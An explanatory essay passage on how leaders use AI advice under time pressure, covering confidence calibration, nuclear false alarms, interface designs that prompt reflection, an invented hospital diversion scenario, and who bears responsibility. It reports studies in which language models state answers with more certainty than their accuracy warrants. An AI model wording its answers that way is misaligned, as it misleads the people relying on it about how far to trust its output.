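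This work compared people who had the probability with people who did not, so the better decisions it found were not necessarily the best possible. The tasks were also hypothetical, and participants were not put under acute stress. A mayor has far more at stake and might cling to a simple instruction. Still, the argument for withholding the probability from leaders because people can't use it looks weak.

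### Reading a language model's confidence

A weather service can compare its probabilities with years of outcomes. A leader who asks a language model for an assessment usually gets fluent sentences and has to judge from them how confident to be. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments in which 301 people read models' answers and explanations and estimated how likely each answer was to be right.

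When the researchers compared a right answer with a wrong one, the models' internal probability was higher for the right answer about 75 to 78 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. People who saw only the usual explanations rated the right answer higher about 59 or 60 per cent of the time. They also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

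Matching the wording to the internal probability, from "I am not sure" to "I am sure", narrowed both gaps. It didn't improve the answers people chose for themselves on the multiple-choice questions, probably because they knew too little to find better ones. An honest expression of doubt can prompt a leader to look for other evidence, but that helps only if the leader has access to some.

By default, models often use words that misstate how certain their answers are. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, asked GPT-4o to include an expression of certainty in each answer. Across five languages, about 15 per cent of its most strongly worded answers were wrong, with 11 per cent in English and 18 per cent in Mandarin. They also cite earlier work in which people relied on plain statements even more than on emphatic ones, so answers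 that give no indication of uncertainty may be the most persuasive. Newer models make fewer mistakes than those studied, but their wording may still fail to show which answers are likely to be wrong.

Hedging can help a great deal if it appears in the right places. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026), 210 people judged whether a worker in a puzzle game had followed an instruction correctly. They rated right and wrong moves the same when messages were generic, but rated right moves 27.7 points higher than wrong ones on a 100-point scale when messages were hedged. The gap was only 8.8 points in an exploratory condition labelled "self-hedged". If that label means the system chose its own hedges, getting the system to express doubt about the right things is harder than getting people to notice it.

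Words for probability are also imprecise. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that language models attach higher probabilities to them than people do. If a model writes "unlikely" for a 25 per cent risk and the mayor takes it to mean 15 per cent, a town whose evacuation threshold is 20 per cent will not evacuate when it should. Asking the model for a number removes this ambiguity, but the number may still be wrong. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) concludes that a model's reported confidence is more closely related to its commitment to an answer than to whether the answer is correct.

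People can learn to correct for a system that is consistently too sure of itself. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, showed 200 participants an AI's answers with confidence scores and asked them to judge whether each was right. Over 50 rounds with immediate feedback, people paired with an overconfident AI improved from 55 to 87 per cent correct. The researchers modelled what they learned with this equation, where c is the AI's stated confidence and v is the accuracy a person attributes to it:

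log(v ÷ (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c ÷ (1 − c))

The term b is general trust in the AI, and w is sensitivity to changes in its confidence. Participants started with b at about 0.6, so they took a stated 50 per cent to mean about 65 per cent. Those who faced an overconfident AI learned to lower b. Reversing w was much harder. When high confidence meant that the AI was probably wrong, 44 per cent of participants failed to learn this.

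The whole exercise took about nine minutes, but a mayor might wait decades to face 50 floods. Emergency services could offer some of this practice by showing leaders old forecasts alongside what happened. But what leaders learned would apply only to the system that made those forecasts, and a software update could make it obsolete.

### How much time a nuclear warning leaves

The mayor's rule needs one change for a nuclear launch, because most of the cost of acting arises only if the alarm is false. Let F be the harm of launching in response to a false alarm, and M the harm of failing to launch in response to a real one. Launching has the lower expected harm when (1 − p) × F is less than p × M, or:

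p > F ÷ (F + M)

M is smaller than it may seem, because retaliation does not stop missiles already in flight. If a country has submarines that could respond after an attack, it would lose some of its missiles by waiting but keep its ability to retaliate. If F is 999 times M, the threshold is 99.9 per cent, which even the two independent alarms in the earlier example would not reach. A much weaker warning can justify starting bomber engines, because doing so does little harm and crews can shut them down again.

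Some of the time pressure in such a crisis comes from missile flight times, which no procedure can lengthen. A missile takes up to about 30 minutes to fly between continents, and one from a submarine in the Atlantic could destroy Moscow less than ten minutes after radar detected it. But the deadline for a decision comes from policy, because leaders have to decide before impact only if they plan to launch their land-based missiles before the enemy can destroy them. Supporters of that policy argue that it deters a surprise attack, but it requires leaders to act on sensor readings when a few more minutes would show whether anything had exploded.

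Petrov had no fixed time limit, but he knew that any delay used up time his leaders might need. In an Associated Press report published by the Los Angeles Times, Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired Russian general and expert on nuclear forces, said that Soviet leaders would have waited for radar confirmation before retaliating. If so, Petrov's judgment mattered less than people commonly believe, because the procedure included a second check. The satellites were meant to extend the warning time from about 15 minutes to 30. The false alarm came in those extra minutes, before radar could have contradicted it, so earlier warning makes a decision safer only if leaders use the added time to check the warning.

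Procedure can also waste time. About three minutes after the first false display on 3 June 1980, NORAD reported that no sensor had detected an attack. The alert still lasted about half an hour more, while officers called a higher-level conference and an airborne command post took off in the Pacific. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* argues that officers followed their checklists despite the evidence because the checklists had no entry for distrusting the display. Officers could at least call NORAD and ask what its sensors showed. If the display had shown an AI-generated assessment, a call might not have helped, because NORAD might not have known how the system had reached it.

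A flood has the same two kinds of deadline, one set by when the water arrives and the other by the town's own procedures. If the mayor doesn't hear of the danger until 11 pm because the forecasting office waited for a scheduled briefing, the town could regain the lost time by changing those procedures.

### When is it biased to distrust a machine?

The European Leadership Network, a think tank on security policy, held a workshop to examine how AI might affect such decisions. *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (Pogrebna and Paul, 2026) describes how groups of military advisers, behavioural scientists and technologists worked through a simulated nuclear crisis three times. The first round had no disruptive technology. The second added AI-generated misinformation, deepfakes and cyber disruptions. The third kept these and added automated warnings at points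 where bias might enter. The warnings did not recommend any action.

Participants identified seven biases, including overconfidence, worst-case thinking and the assumption that an adversary always acts in bad faith. They also said that groups trusted AI selectively, accepting its output only when it matched their views. Some worried that leaders would be tempted to take greater risks if told that the probability of conflict was low.

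These are informed reflections more than measurements. Pogrebna and Paul do not report the number of participants, any effect sizes, or whether the bias warnings improved decisions. Every group took the rounds in the same order, so practice could explain any change between rounds. The workshop also did not induce acute stress.

Selective trust can be reasonable. Under Bayes' rule, a person with good reason to think an attack unlikely should require stronger evidence to believe a warning than to believe a report of no attack. Petrov correctly dismissed a warning that contradicted his expectations. Selective trust becomes a bias when people discount unwelcome output no matter how reliable its source has been, or accept welcome output without checking where it came from. A test for this bias would have to vary the machine's accuracy separately from its agreement with the group.

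### What the American and Chinese presidents agreed

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to the White House's summary, they also stressed the need to develop military AI prudently and responsibly. Their statement involved only two of the nine nuclear-armed states and had neither the legal force of a treaty nor any means of verification.

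The promise covers the final decision, so a system that launched missiles by itself would clearly break it. It does not mention the software that detects launches, estimates the probability of an attack or recommends a response. It also does not set a minimum time for deliberation, require an independent second source or define human control, which could mean anything from a considered judgment to a signature on the only option displayed. A government could replace an officer in Petrov's position with an AI system, send the system's assessment straight to the president and still claim to have kept the promise.

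## Interface designs that ask the leader to think first

A person who only approves what a machine recommends has little control over the decision, so designers have proposed ways to make people think before they agree. Each design adds a step, which takes time that a leader in an emergency may not have. Most of the tests used members of the public on low-stakes tasks. Two tests imposed time limits, but neither tried to cause acute stress, so any account of how these designs fail under stress is partly inference.

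### Recording a judgment before seeing the advice

In the simplest design, the leader sees the facts, enters a decision, and only then sees the machine's advice and may revise. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* tested this in an experiment with 316 people, who spent 20 minutes choosing medicines for imaginary aliens by working through logical rules. The AI's advice earned 70 per cent of the possible points. These are the results for people who worked against a timer:

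| | Score | Seconds per puzzle | Agreed with advice that was wrong or second-best |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 51% | 44 | |
| Advice shown first | 74% | 41 | 59% |
| Own answer first | 76% | 55 | 44% |

Answering before seeing the advice made people less likely to follow bad advice but added 14 seconds per puzzle. Without a timer, the order made no significant difference to accuracy, speed or over-reliance.

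Whether those 14 seconds matter depends on how many cases are waiting. At these speeds, a person who saw the advice first would finish about 29 puzzles in 20 minutes and score about 22 points, while someone who answered first would finish about 22 puzzles and score about 17. A paramedic sorting casualties after a train crash also has many cases waiting and may do better with the advice first. A hospital director with ten minutes for a single decision can spare the 14 seconds to answer before seeing the advice.

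Some people also need this step more than others. The researchers split participants in half by how often they agreed with bad advice. On hard puzzles, the more compliant half did better when they had to answer first. Under time pressure, the less compliant half outscored both the AI and people without AI, while the more compliant half did not outscore the AI. This difference is partly built into the comparison, because agreeing with bad advice lowers a score. But people's behaviour in the first ten minutes predicted how they behaved in the next ten, so an organisation could find out in training who tends to defer.

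Under stress, the main danger is committing too early. The trauma clinicians studied by Mastrianni and colleagues chose an answer in about half of their decisions after hearing the ambulance report and vital signs but before any examination findings. They changed only 11 per cent of their first answers. Stress seems to make it harder to change course, and recording an answer may make it harder still. An interface would be safer if it asked the leader for a provisional decision and the fact that would change it.

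### Prompts that force a check

Medicine and aviation had prompts to think first long before AI. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) cites checklists, "diagnostic time-outs" and rules that make a doctor name an alternative before accepting a diagnosis.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied the idea to AI advice. Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly three times out of four. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others first had to click a button, give their own answer or wait 30 seconds.

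When the AI chose the wrong ingredient, people followed its suggestion 64 per cent of the time if they saw it immediately, and 48 per cent of the time if they faced one of the three obstacles. The obstacles raised the share of right choices on these meals from 8 to 27 per cent. But people with no AI got 49 per cent right, so the obstacles undid less than half of the harm.

Across all meals, the obstacles made no significant difference (57 per cent right, against 56). Since a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, these figures imply that when the AI was right, accuracy fell from about 72 to 67 per cent. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) describes the same trade-off, in which forcing people to think also makes them reject good advice.

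Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three such methods failed to reduce the bias caused by AI recommendations about whether psychiatric patients would become violent. The methods failed particularly with people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, various interventions improved appropriate reliance in seven experiments, worsened it in five and had no clear effect in six.

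A pause helps only if the person uses it to think. A stressed leader may just click through the prompt, especially if the same one appears every time. A compulsory wait can also be dangerous, for example if the machine has detected a gas leak. Prompts for emergencies should therefore be rare and ask about something specific that the leader can act on, such as "Has anyone looked at the valve?" rather than "Are you sure?"

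### Evidence for and against each option

In 2023 the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed "evaluative AI", in which the leader considers a possible conclusion and the software shows the evidence for and against it, without making a recommendation. One of the TADMUS displays for naval officers worked in much the same way. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) contrasts evaluative AI with the usual approach, "recommend and defend".

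The most favourable test is *From Evidence to Decision* (2024), in which 302 members of the public judged whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. The AI was wrong about six of them. People who saw a recommendation with an explanation agreed with the AI on 74 per cent of the houses it got wrong, compared with 53 per cent for people who saw only the evidence for and against each price range. The evidence-only group also disagreed with the AI more often when it was right (24 per cent, against 18). People in both groups took about 18 minutes in total. But misleading evidence was as dangerous as a misleading recommendation. In a smaller follow-up, the evidence on one expensive house pointed to a medium price, and every participant who saw the evidence for all three ranges chose medium.

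*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) found no such benefit. 375 people in Germany estimated the probability that each of four individuals earned more than the median income. The researchers scored the estimates by their average squared error, so lower was better, and always answering 50 per cent would score 0.25. People who saw only the AI's probability scored 0.173, and those who could open the evidence for and against scored 0.230. This difference was not statistically significant, and each person made only four estimates. Those who could open the evidence did take significantly longer, at 52 seconds per estimate against 41.

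When describing how they had decided, people who could open the evidence also mentioned about half as many personal characteristics as people without AI (1.6 against 3.1). They may have read the AI's evidence instead of the facts. The AI's accuracy may also help explain why the two experiments had different results. It was wrong about half of the houses but only about a quarter of the incomes, so doubting it was the right choice more often in the first experiment.

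Comparing lists of evidence is hard for a leader whose working memory is overloaded. One remedy is to provide the evidence before the emergency begins. Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, asked 32 professional pilots to choose alternative airports in simulated emergencies. One version of the software recommended up to three airports once the emergency had started. Another made no recommendations but marked problems at nearby airports, such as a wet runway, throughout the normal flight. Pilots with this continuous support thought more about matters that the system did not cover. When the software combined this support with recommendations, they also decided faster. This approach is promising for leaders under stress because they can do much of the reading while they are still calm.

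### Several options in place of one

Software can also offer a short list of options and leave the choice to the leader. French and Lindsay (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in Military Decision-Making*, argue that this is the best role for AI in military command. The software could process data quickly, propose courses of action and challenge assumptions, while a person would still make the decision.

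In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) tested whether a list protects judgment. They asked 228 American critical-care physicians to decide how much fluid and blood-pressure medication to give in difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Five experts had rated every possible treatment beforehand.

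| What the physicians saw | Chose an optimal treatment | Would have done so by always following the AI |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 47.1% | |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians did significantly better with a single recommendation than with options to avoid. The single recommendation's advantage over no advice or a list of options could be due to chance. Still, the result counts against the idea that a list automatically leaves people freer to think. Physicians who saw a list chose one of its treatments 38.5 per cent of the time, while unaided physicians chose those treatments 15.6 per cent of the time. A bad list influenced physicians' choices about as much as a good one.

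Physicians who saw one poor recommendation often chose a slightly different treatment, and these choices were much more likely to be optimal than those that differed more from the recommendation. One physician said the AI made them feel "like someone else was watching over me". A single proposal may be easier to criticise than three competing ones, particularly for experienced people, who rarely compare options in an emergency. The physicians took a median of 106 seconds per case, so the experiment does not show what they would do if they had only ten seconds.

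### Software that asks questions or gives reasons for doubt

Prompting people to check a recommendation does little if they have already seen evidence against it and still defer to the machine. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) calls this deference strong automation bias and discusses two remedies. One is a "reflection machine", which asks the user why the system made its recommendation, what else could explain the facts and what the system might have overlooked. The other is a "defeater", a built-in signal that gives the user a reason to doubt the recommendation.

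Defeaters come in two kinds. An undercutting defeater casts doubt on the data, for instance by showing that a bed count is 40 minutes old. A rebutting defeater offers evidence for a different conclusion, for instance that eight patients are about to go home. Jovchevski and colleagues prefer rebutting defeaters for countering automation bias. In an emergency, undercutting defeaters may be more useful, because one phone call can often confirm whether a number is out of date.

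The paper is a philosophical argument and reports no experiment, so it doesn't measure how much these tools help or how much time they take. It recommends them for tasks without severe time pressure and acknowledges that too many defeaters would overload people or become a formality. It suggests unpredictable follow-up questions that adapt to each answer, to keep users from answering reflection machines mechanically. That might work in a planning meeting, but a commander with four minutes left doesn't have time for an open-ended conversation with a computer.

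Jovchevski and colleagues also argue that questions carry less risk of automation bias because they do not state facts. This is doubtful because asking "Could the sensor be faulty?" implies that the sensor is worth worrying about, and a stressed leader might spend the remaining time on it.

### Explanations

Explanations are meant to help people judge whether to follow a recommendation. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) examined whether they can also do harm. In their experiment, 200 people judged whether each of 12 cars was worth more than $15,000, then saw an AI's answer and could change their own. About half of the participants also saw how much the car's features had contributed to the AI's answer. The researchers had altered the data so that the AI was right only half the time.

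On average, participants changed one right answer to a wrong one and corrected 0.6 wrong answers, so the advice left them slightly worse off. People who found the AI more transparent made more changes of both kinds. In the researchers' statistical model, feeling that one understood the AI was directly linked to fewer harmful changes. But it was also linked to greater trust in the AI's competence and to holding the AI responsible for the result, which were both linked to more harmful changes. Together, these indirect links outweighed the direct benefit.

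This does not establish that explanations increase harmful reliance. The researchers randomly assigned the explanations, but not how transparent people found the AI, how much they trusted it or whom they held responsible. The correlation between seeing an explanation and making harmful changes was 0.105, which is not statistically significant in a group of 200. Participants also answered the questions about trust after the task, so some may have called the AI competent to justify having followed it. The link with responsibility still deserves attention, because leaders who feel that the AI is responsible for a decision have less reason to check it.

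Explanations also take time. In the German income experiment, people spent 57 seconds per estimate when they saw the AI's probability and its evidence, and 41 seconds when they saw only the probability. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. For a leader under stress, a page of fluent reasoning takes too much effort to check to meet that condition, but a line such as "based on the 20:22 bed count" meets it because somebody can check the count.

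### What if the machine decides better alone?

Extra steps can lead to deaths if the machine would have decided better without the leader. Suppose the machine makes the right choice in 95 of 100 emergencies and its users do so in only 80. Whenever a prompt leads someone to reject correct advice, a patient may die who would have survived if the machine had acted alone.

The best-known evidence for this objection is *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), in which Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95 per cent interval −0.39 to −0.07). Adding a person tended to lower performance when the AI was better alone and to raise it when the person was. The losses were mainly in tasks that required a decision.

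Those experiments date from 2023 or earlier, and AI has improved much since then. Newer results still depend on whether the person or the AI is better at the task. In the 2026 forecasting contest on technology ventures, combining people with AI did not beat the best model. In the sepsis cases, the AI was weaker than the physicians, and physicians who saw a recommendation did far better than the AI alone.

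The meal experiment allows a rough estimate of when friction is worthwhile. The obstacles cost about 5 percentage points of accuracy when the AI was right and gained 19 when it was wrong. If w is the share of advice that is wrong, they improve accuracy overall only when:

19 × w > 5 × (1 − w)

This is true when the AI is wrong more than about 21 per cent of the time. In the house-price experiment, the threshold is at least 24 per cent. If the AI is wrong only 5 per cent of the time, the obstacles in the meal experiment would cause about four extra errors in every 100 decisions.

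This estimate assumes that people would respond to a better AI in the same way and that all errors are equally bad. If following wrong advice does ten times as much harm as rejecting right advice, the threshold falls from 21 to about 3 per cent. Friction therefore makes most sense before an irreversible action that could do great harm, such as a missile strike. The objection is right for routine decisions on which an AI has a long and excellent record, and designers should remove the extra steps there.

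An AI with an excellent record may still do badly in unfamiliar situations. Sivaraman and colleagues also compared their AI's recommendations with the treatments given to 6,928 earlier sepsis patients. The recommendations were better overall, but this advantage disappeared among patients whose possible treatments varied widely. Leaders most want help with unusual cases, where the AI's average record is least informative. But people struggle with unusual cases too, and unaided physicians chose an optimal treatment less than half the time.

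Value judgments are another reason to involve a person, but they do not require a pause during every emergency. Leaders can often make them in advance, as with the mayor's evacuation threshold.

Shared errors are a stronger reason. Suppose five hospitals each make a certain mistake on 2 per cent of nights. If their mistakes are independent, all five will make it on the same night about three times in a billion. If they all use the same software and the same fault causes the mistake, all five can make it together on 2 per cent of nights. The unaided physicians chose an average of 7.7 different treatments for each sepsis case. That much variation is bad for many patients, but it prevents one error from reaching all of them.

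Accountability is the hardest of these reasons to defend if preserving it leads to more deaths. But it has some practical value, because an organisation that cannot reconstruct why it acted will find it hard to improve its next decision.

### Ten minutes to decide about ambulances

An invented example shows how some of these designs could work together. At 21:00, ambulances are bringing casualties from a coach crash to a hospital whose emergency department is nearly full. The duty director has until 21:10 to decide whether to divert ambulances, which means asking the ambulance service to take new patients elsewhere. If the hospital stays open, there may be no free resuscitation bay for a critically ill patient, but diverting will add 18 minutes to patients' journeys.

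The hospital, its neighbours and the ambulance service agreed on the rules months earlier:

- The hospital should normally divert if the chance of running out of resuscitation bays within the hour is above 30 per cent.
- Patients too unstable for the longer journey come in regardless.
- Only the director or a named deputy can order a diversion, and the software cannot send the order.
- If nobody decides by the deadline, the hospital stays open and the deputy takes over.
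- A second hospital nearby cannot divert without the regional controller's consent, so that one software fault cannot close them all.

| Time | On the screen | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 21:00 | Occupied bays, ambulances on the way, journey times to other hospitals and the time of each update. No forecast or recommendation | The senior nurse reads out the main figures |
| 21:01 | Buttons for "divert", "stay open" and "divert minor cases", with a space for the fact that would change the choice | The director chooses "stay open" and adds "unless every bay is full" |
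| 21:02 | "Divert. 55% chance of no free bay within the hour; threshold 30%." Below it: "Bays 5 and 6 last updated at 20:22. If both are free, the chance is 12%" | The director sees that the advice conflicts with the first choice and depends on old data |
| 21:03 | One question: "Who has seen bays 5 and 6?" | The nurse goes to look |
| 21:04 | The same question and the time left | The director phones the nearest hospital to ask about its capacity |
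| 21:05 | Both bays marked free, with the nurse's name and the time | The nurse confirms this by phone |
| 21:06 | "Stay open. 12% chance of no free bay within the hour; threshold 30%" | The director asks whether anyone knows of another problem |
| 21:07 | The three buttons again, with a space for a one-line reason | The director chooses "stay open" |
| 21:08 | The message to the ambulance service | The dispatcher reads it back |
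| 21:09 | Confirmation that the service has received it | The nurse prepares the two bays |
| 21:10 | A reminder to review the decision at 21:30 | The director returns to other work |

The director gives a first judgment, then sees one forecast, the agreed threshold and one defeater. The screen doesn't show a long explanation or list evidence for all three choices. If the bed data had been current and the advice had matched the director's first choice, the question would not have appeared and the director could have finished by about 21:03.

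The system logs both choices, the reasons, everything on the screen, the age of the data, and who checked the bays and when. It prompts the director for a reason whether they follow the advice or reject it. Jovchevski and colleagues warn that when staff must justify only their departures from a recommendation, disagreeing becomes burdensome and therefore rare. The log could similarly discourage directors from changing a recorded first choice if they fear looking weak, so reviewers should not treat a change of mind as a fault.

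### Drills with planted errors

The hospital can test whether this design works by planting wrong advice in drills. Ordinary use is not enough of a test, because wrong advice may be rare and nobody may notice it. French and Lindsay describe a 1992 flight-simulator study in which an automated checklist advised crews to shut down one engine although the instruments showed worse damage to the other. Three-quarters of these crews followed the advice, while only a quarter of crews with a paper checklist shut down the same engine. In a later study, people with an automated aid noticed 59 per cent of the problems it failed to announce, and people without one noticed 97 per cent.

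The hospital's drill should test both kinds of error. Directors would know that some drills contain mistakes, but not which ones. After several cases with sound advice, one director would get a recommendation to divert based on a bed count that had stopped updating. Another would get no warning even though a ward had just closed. If half the advice were wrong, as in the car-price experiment, directors would soon distrust all of it, and the hospital would learn little about how they use the advice on an ordinary night.

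The organisers would randomly assign directors to the ten-minute design, a plain recommendation or no AI. The group without AI would show how many directors get the case wrong on their own. The main measure should be the final decision, because asking every group for a first answer would expose the plain-recommendation group to part of the design being tested. The organisers should also count how often directors reject sound advice and how long they take, since directors could catch every planted error if the design made them distrust all advice.

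One hospital has too few directors to test the new design in a drill. Suppose 60 per cent of directors follow the planted error when they see a plain recommendation, and 30 per cent do so with the new design. The drill would need about 42 directors in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference, so a whole region would have to take part.

Some sessions should add alarms, interruptions and incomplete reports, with heart-rate monitors to check that these cause stress. Others should be calm, because drills held only under pressure could teach directors to rush. In an earlier version of the alien experiment, people who had worked against a timer kept hurrying after it was gone. If directors with the new design follow the planted errors as often as those with a plain recommendation, the hospital should remove the extra steps.

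## Who answers for a decision made on a machine's advice

Suppose the hospital director keeps the emergency department open and a patient dies because every resuscitation bay is full. The log will show that the director made the decision, but that isn't enough to determine who is to blame for the death, because the director relied on a forecast from software that a supplier built, the hospital's board bought and other staff supplied with data. Being responsible can also mean having to explain a decision, deserving blame for it or being liable in court. A director who acted sensibly on wrong information owes the family an explanation but may not deserve blame.

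### Can a machine's error leave nobody to blame?

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that machines that learn can leave nobody responsible for what they do. He held that people are responsible only if they know the relevant facts, decide freely and can choose among suitable alternatives. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer specifies how it will behave, and anyone who operates it accepts responsibility for the results. If a candle burns a house down in normal use, the owner is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. This arrangement fails when a machine keeps learning, because neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what it will do. One of his examples is an adaptive lift that strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour and makes him miss an important meeting.

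Matthias considers human checking only in a footnote about software that diagnoses lung cancer where no senior pathologist is available. He writes that asking an expert to verify every diagnosis is no solution, because nobody would need the machine if an expert were there. When leaders use decision support, an expert is usually present but often lacks time, and a commander with time to read every source would have little need for a summary.

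In *Killer robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers trying to surrender. He thought it would be unfair to blame the programmers if they had warned buyers of the risk, or if the machine had learned to act in ways they could not predict. The commander who sent the aircraft resembles an officer who fires artillery knowing that some shells will miss. But the more the machine chooses its own targets, the less fair it is to blame the commander for its choices. Punishing the machine would be pointless unless it could suffer. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons is unethical, because we owe even an enemy someone who accepts responsibility for their death.

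He thought that requiring a person to approve each attack would avoid the problem for a while, but not if that person relied on an AI for the facts. His example is a fighter pilot whose computer turns radar data into icons marked as friend or foe. The officers on the *Vincennes* acted on a similar label, although a crew member had typed it.

### Why designers, commanders and institutions can still be responsible

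The usual reply is that the machine is a tool, and that people can be responsible for using it without foreseeing everything it does. If a hospital's software gives wrong advice in 2 per cent of cases, the managers who adopted it knew, or should have found out, that it would sometimes be wrong, even though nobody could predict in which cases. They can explain why they thought 2 per cent acceptable, how they tested the software and what checks they gave the staff.

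This reply works well for most decision support. Sparrow's argument about the commander applies only to a machine that makes its own choices in a strong sense, and software that ranks options for a person does not. The reply works less well when everyone took reasonable care, because a death may then be an accident for which nobody deserves blame. Matthias notes that societies already accept some accidents of this kind and share the cost through taxes and insurance. This arrangement becomes unfair if an organisation can make its own carelessness look like an accident by putting software between the people who set a policy and the people the policy harms.

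Criminal responsibility is harder to establish because it usually requires a guilty state of mind. The legal researcher Marta Bo explains in the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026) that failing to take precautions before an attack is not in itself a war crime. But a gross failure to verify a target can be evidence of the intent, knowledge or recklessness that the crime requires. Bo expects opaque AI systems to make investigations harder. She also argues that setting up such a system with outdated data would itself breach the duty to take precautions. The law could therefore apply to the people who configured the software as well as the officer who used it.

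### The person nearest the controls

In practice, blame often falls on an operator who had little power to prevent the failure. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Blaming the operator protects the reputation of the system and of the people behind it.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, and a presidential commission wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures". But a pipe involved in the accident had been causing trouble for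 weeks, and the plant's managers had chosen not to shut down the reactor to fix it.

Elish accepts that the operators' actions made the accident worse. The idea of a crumple zone does not establish how much blame they deserved, and not every operator who is blamed is a scapegoat. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors did not charge the company, and the safety driver, who had been streaming a television show, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver was at fault, but Uber had also made the driver's job to watch a car that mostly drove itself, a task people do badly.

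A responsibility gap and a crumple zone can occur in the same accident. If nobody clearly deserves the blame, the public may still blame only the person whose name is on the log.

### Meaningful human control when a person formally decides

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful human control in 2018, mainly with autonomous weapons in mind. The first, which they called tracking, requires the people and machines together to respond reliably to the relevant human reasons. If a commander would never attack a building with children inside, for example, the presence of children must stop the attack, whichever building they are in and whenever they arrive. An image classifier that told wolves from huskies by detecting snow in the background would fail this condition, even if it got every test photograph right.

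The other condition, tracing, requires at least one person who both understands what the system can do and recognises that others may justly hold them responsible for its effects. If the programmers know the system's limits but think the commander alone is responsible for its use, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the system, nobody meets the condition.

Neither condition requires a person to approve every action, and approval alone does not satisfy either. If an officer would have approved the attack whether or not the screen showed children, that approval does not help meet the tracking condition. Meaningful control also does not guarantee good conduct, since a commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack may be fully in control of it.

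Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) argue in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* that a person who formally makes the decision with a support system may still be unable to catch the machine's mistakes, though catching them is one of the main reasons for having a person there. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) similarly argue in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* that the word "support" implies such systems strengthen the human role, when they sometimes weaken it.

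Amoroso and his co-authors distinguish two causes of time shortage. In nuclear warning, the shortage is inherent because missiles arrive so quickly, and checking an AI's alert could use up any time gained by detecting a launch sooner. In other cases, superiors create the shortage by demanding that people keep up with the machine. In the disputed reports from Gaza, an anonymous source described a rise from 50 targets a year to 100 a day. The reports also included a remark that officers felt judged by how many targets they produced.

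Responsibility depends partly on whether someone chose the time limit. Nobody on the defending side chose the speed of an incoming missile, but a superior who sets a quota has chosen how little time each case will get, and should answer for the mistakes that follow.

Amoroso and colleagues propose that decision-makers must be able to assess whether the machine's conclusions are true, form a considered judgment about its advice, foresee the likely effects of acting on it and filter out what is unsound. They recommend interfaces that slow people down before grave decisions, a clear division of duties along the chain of command, and training that encourages scepticism. They would like a treaty to require all this, or national military manuals if that is impossible. The standard is sensible but does not specify how much time a considered judgment needs. When the situation itself leaves too little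 time, such a judgment may be impossible, and leaders would have to do most of the thinking beforehand or decline to rely on the system.

Their legal conclusion about Gaza goes beyond the evidence. Citing the same journalism, they write that the systems were wrong in about 10 per cent of cases, and infer that Israel accepted that it was virtually certain to hit people it must not attack. If the list held 37,000 names, that would be 3,700 people, which is appalling. But every method of choosing targets makes some mistakes, including those that use no software. A known error rate is unlawful mainly when the attacker could have reduced it and did not, so the legal case depends on which feasible checks the officers skipped.

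### Whom do observers blame?

A leader may follow a machine because rejecting it seems riskier for their career. Experiments on blame suggest that this fear is sometimes justified.

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors. In one case, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a patient's brain.

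| What the jurors read | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist had no AI | 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and jurors learned how often its all-clear results are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The radiologist made the same mistake every time, but the risk of losing the case was more than twice as high in the last row as in the third. A doctor who knows this has a reason to agree with the AI even when it seems wrong.

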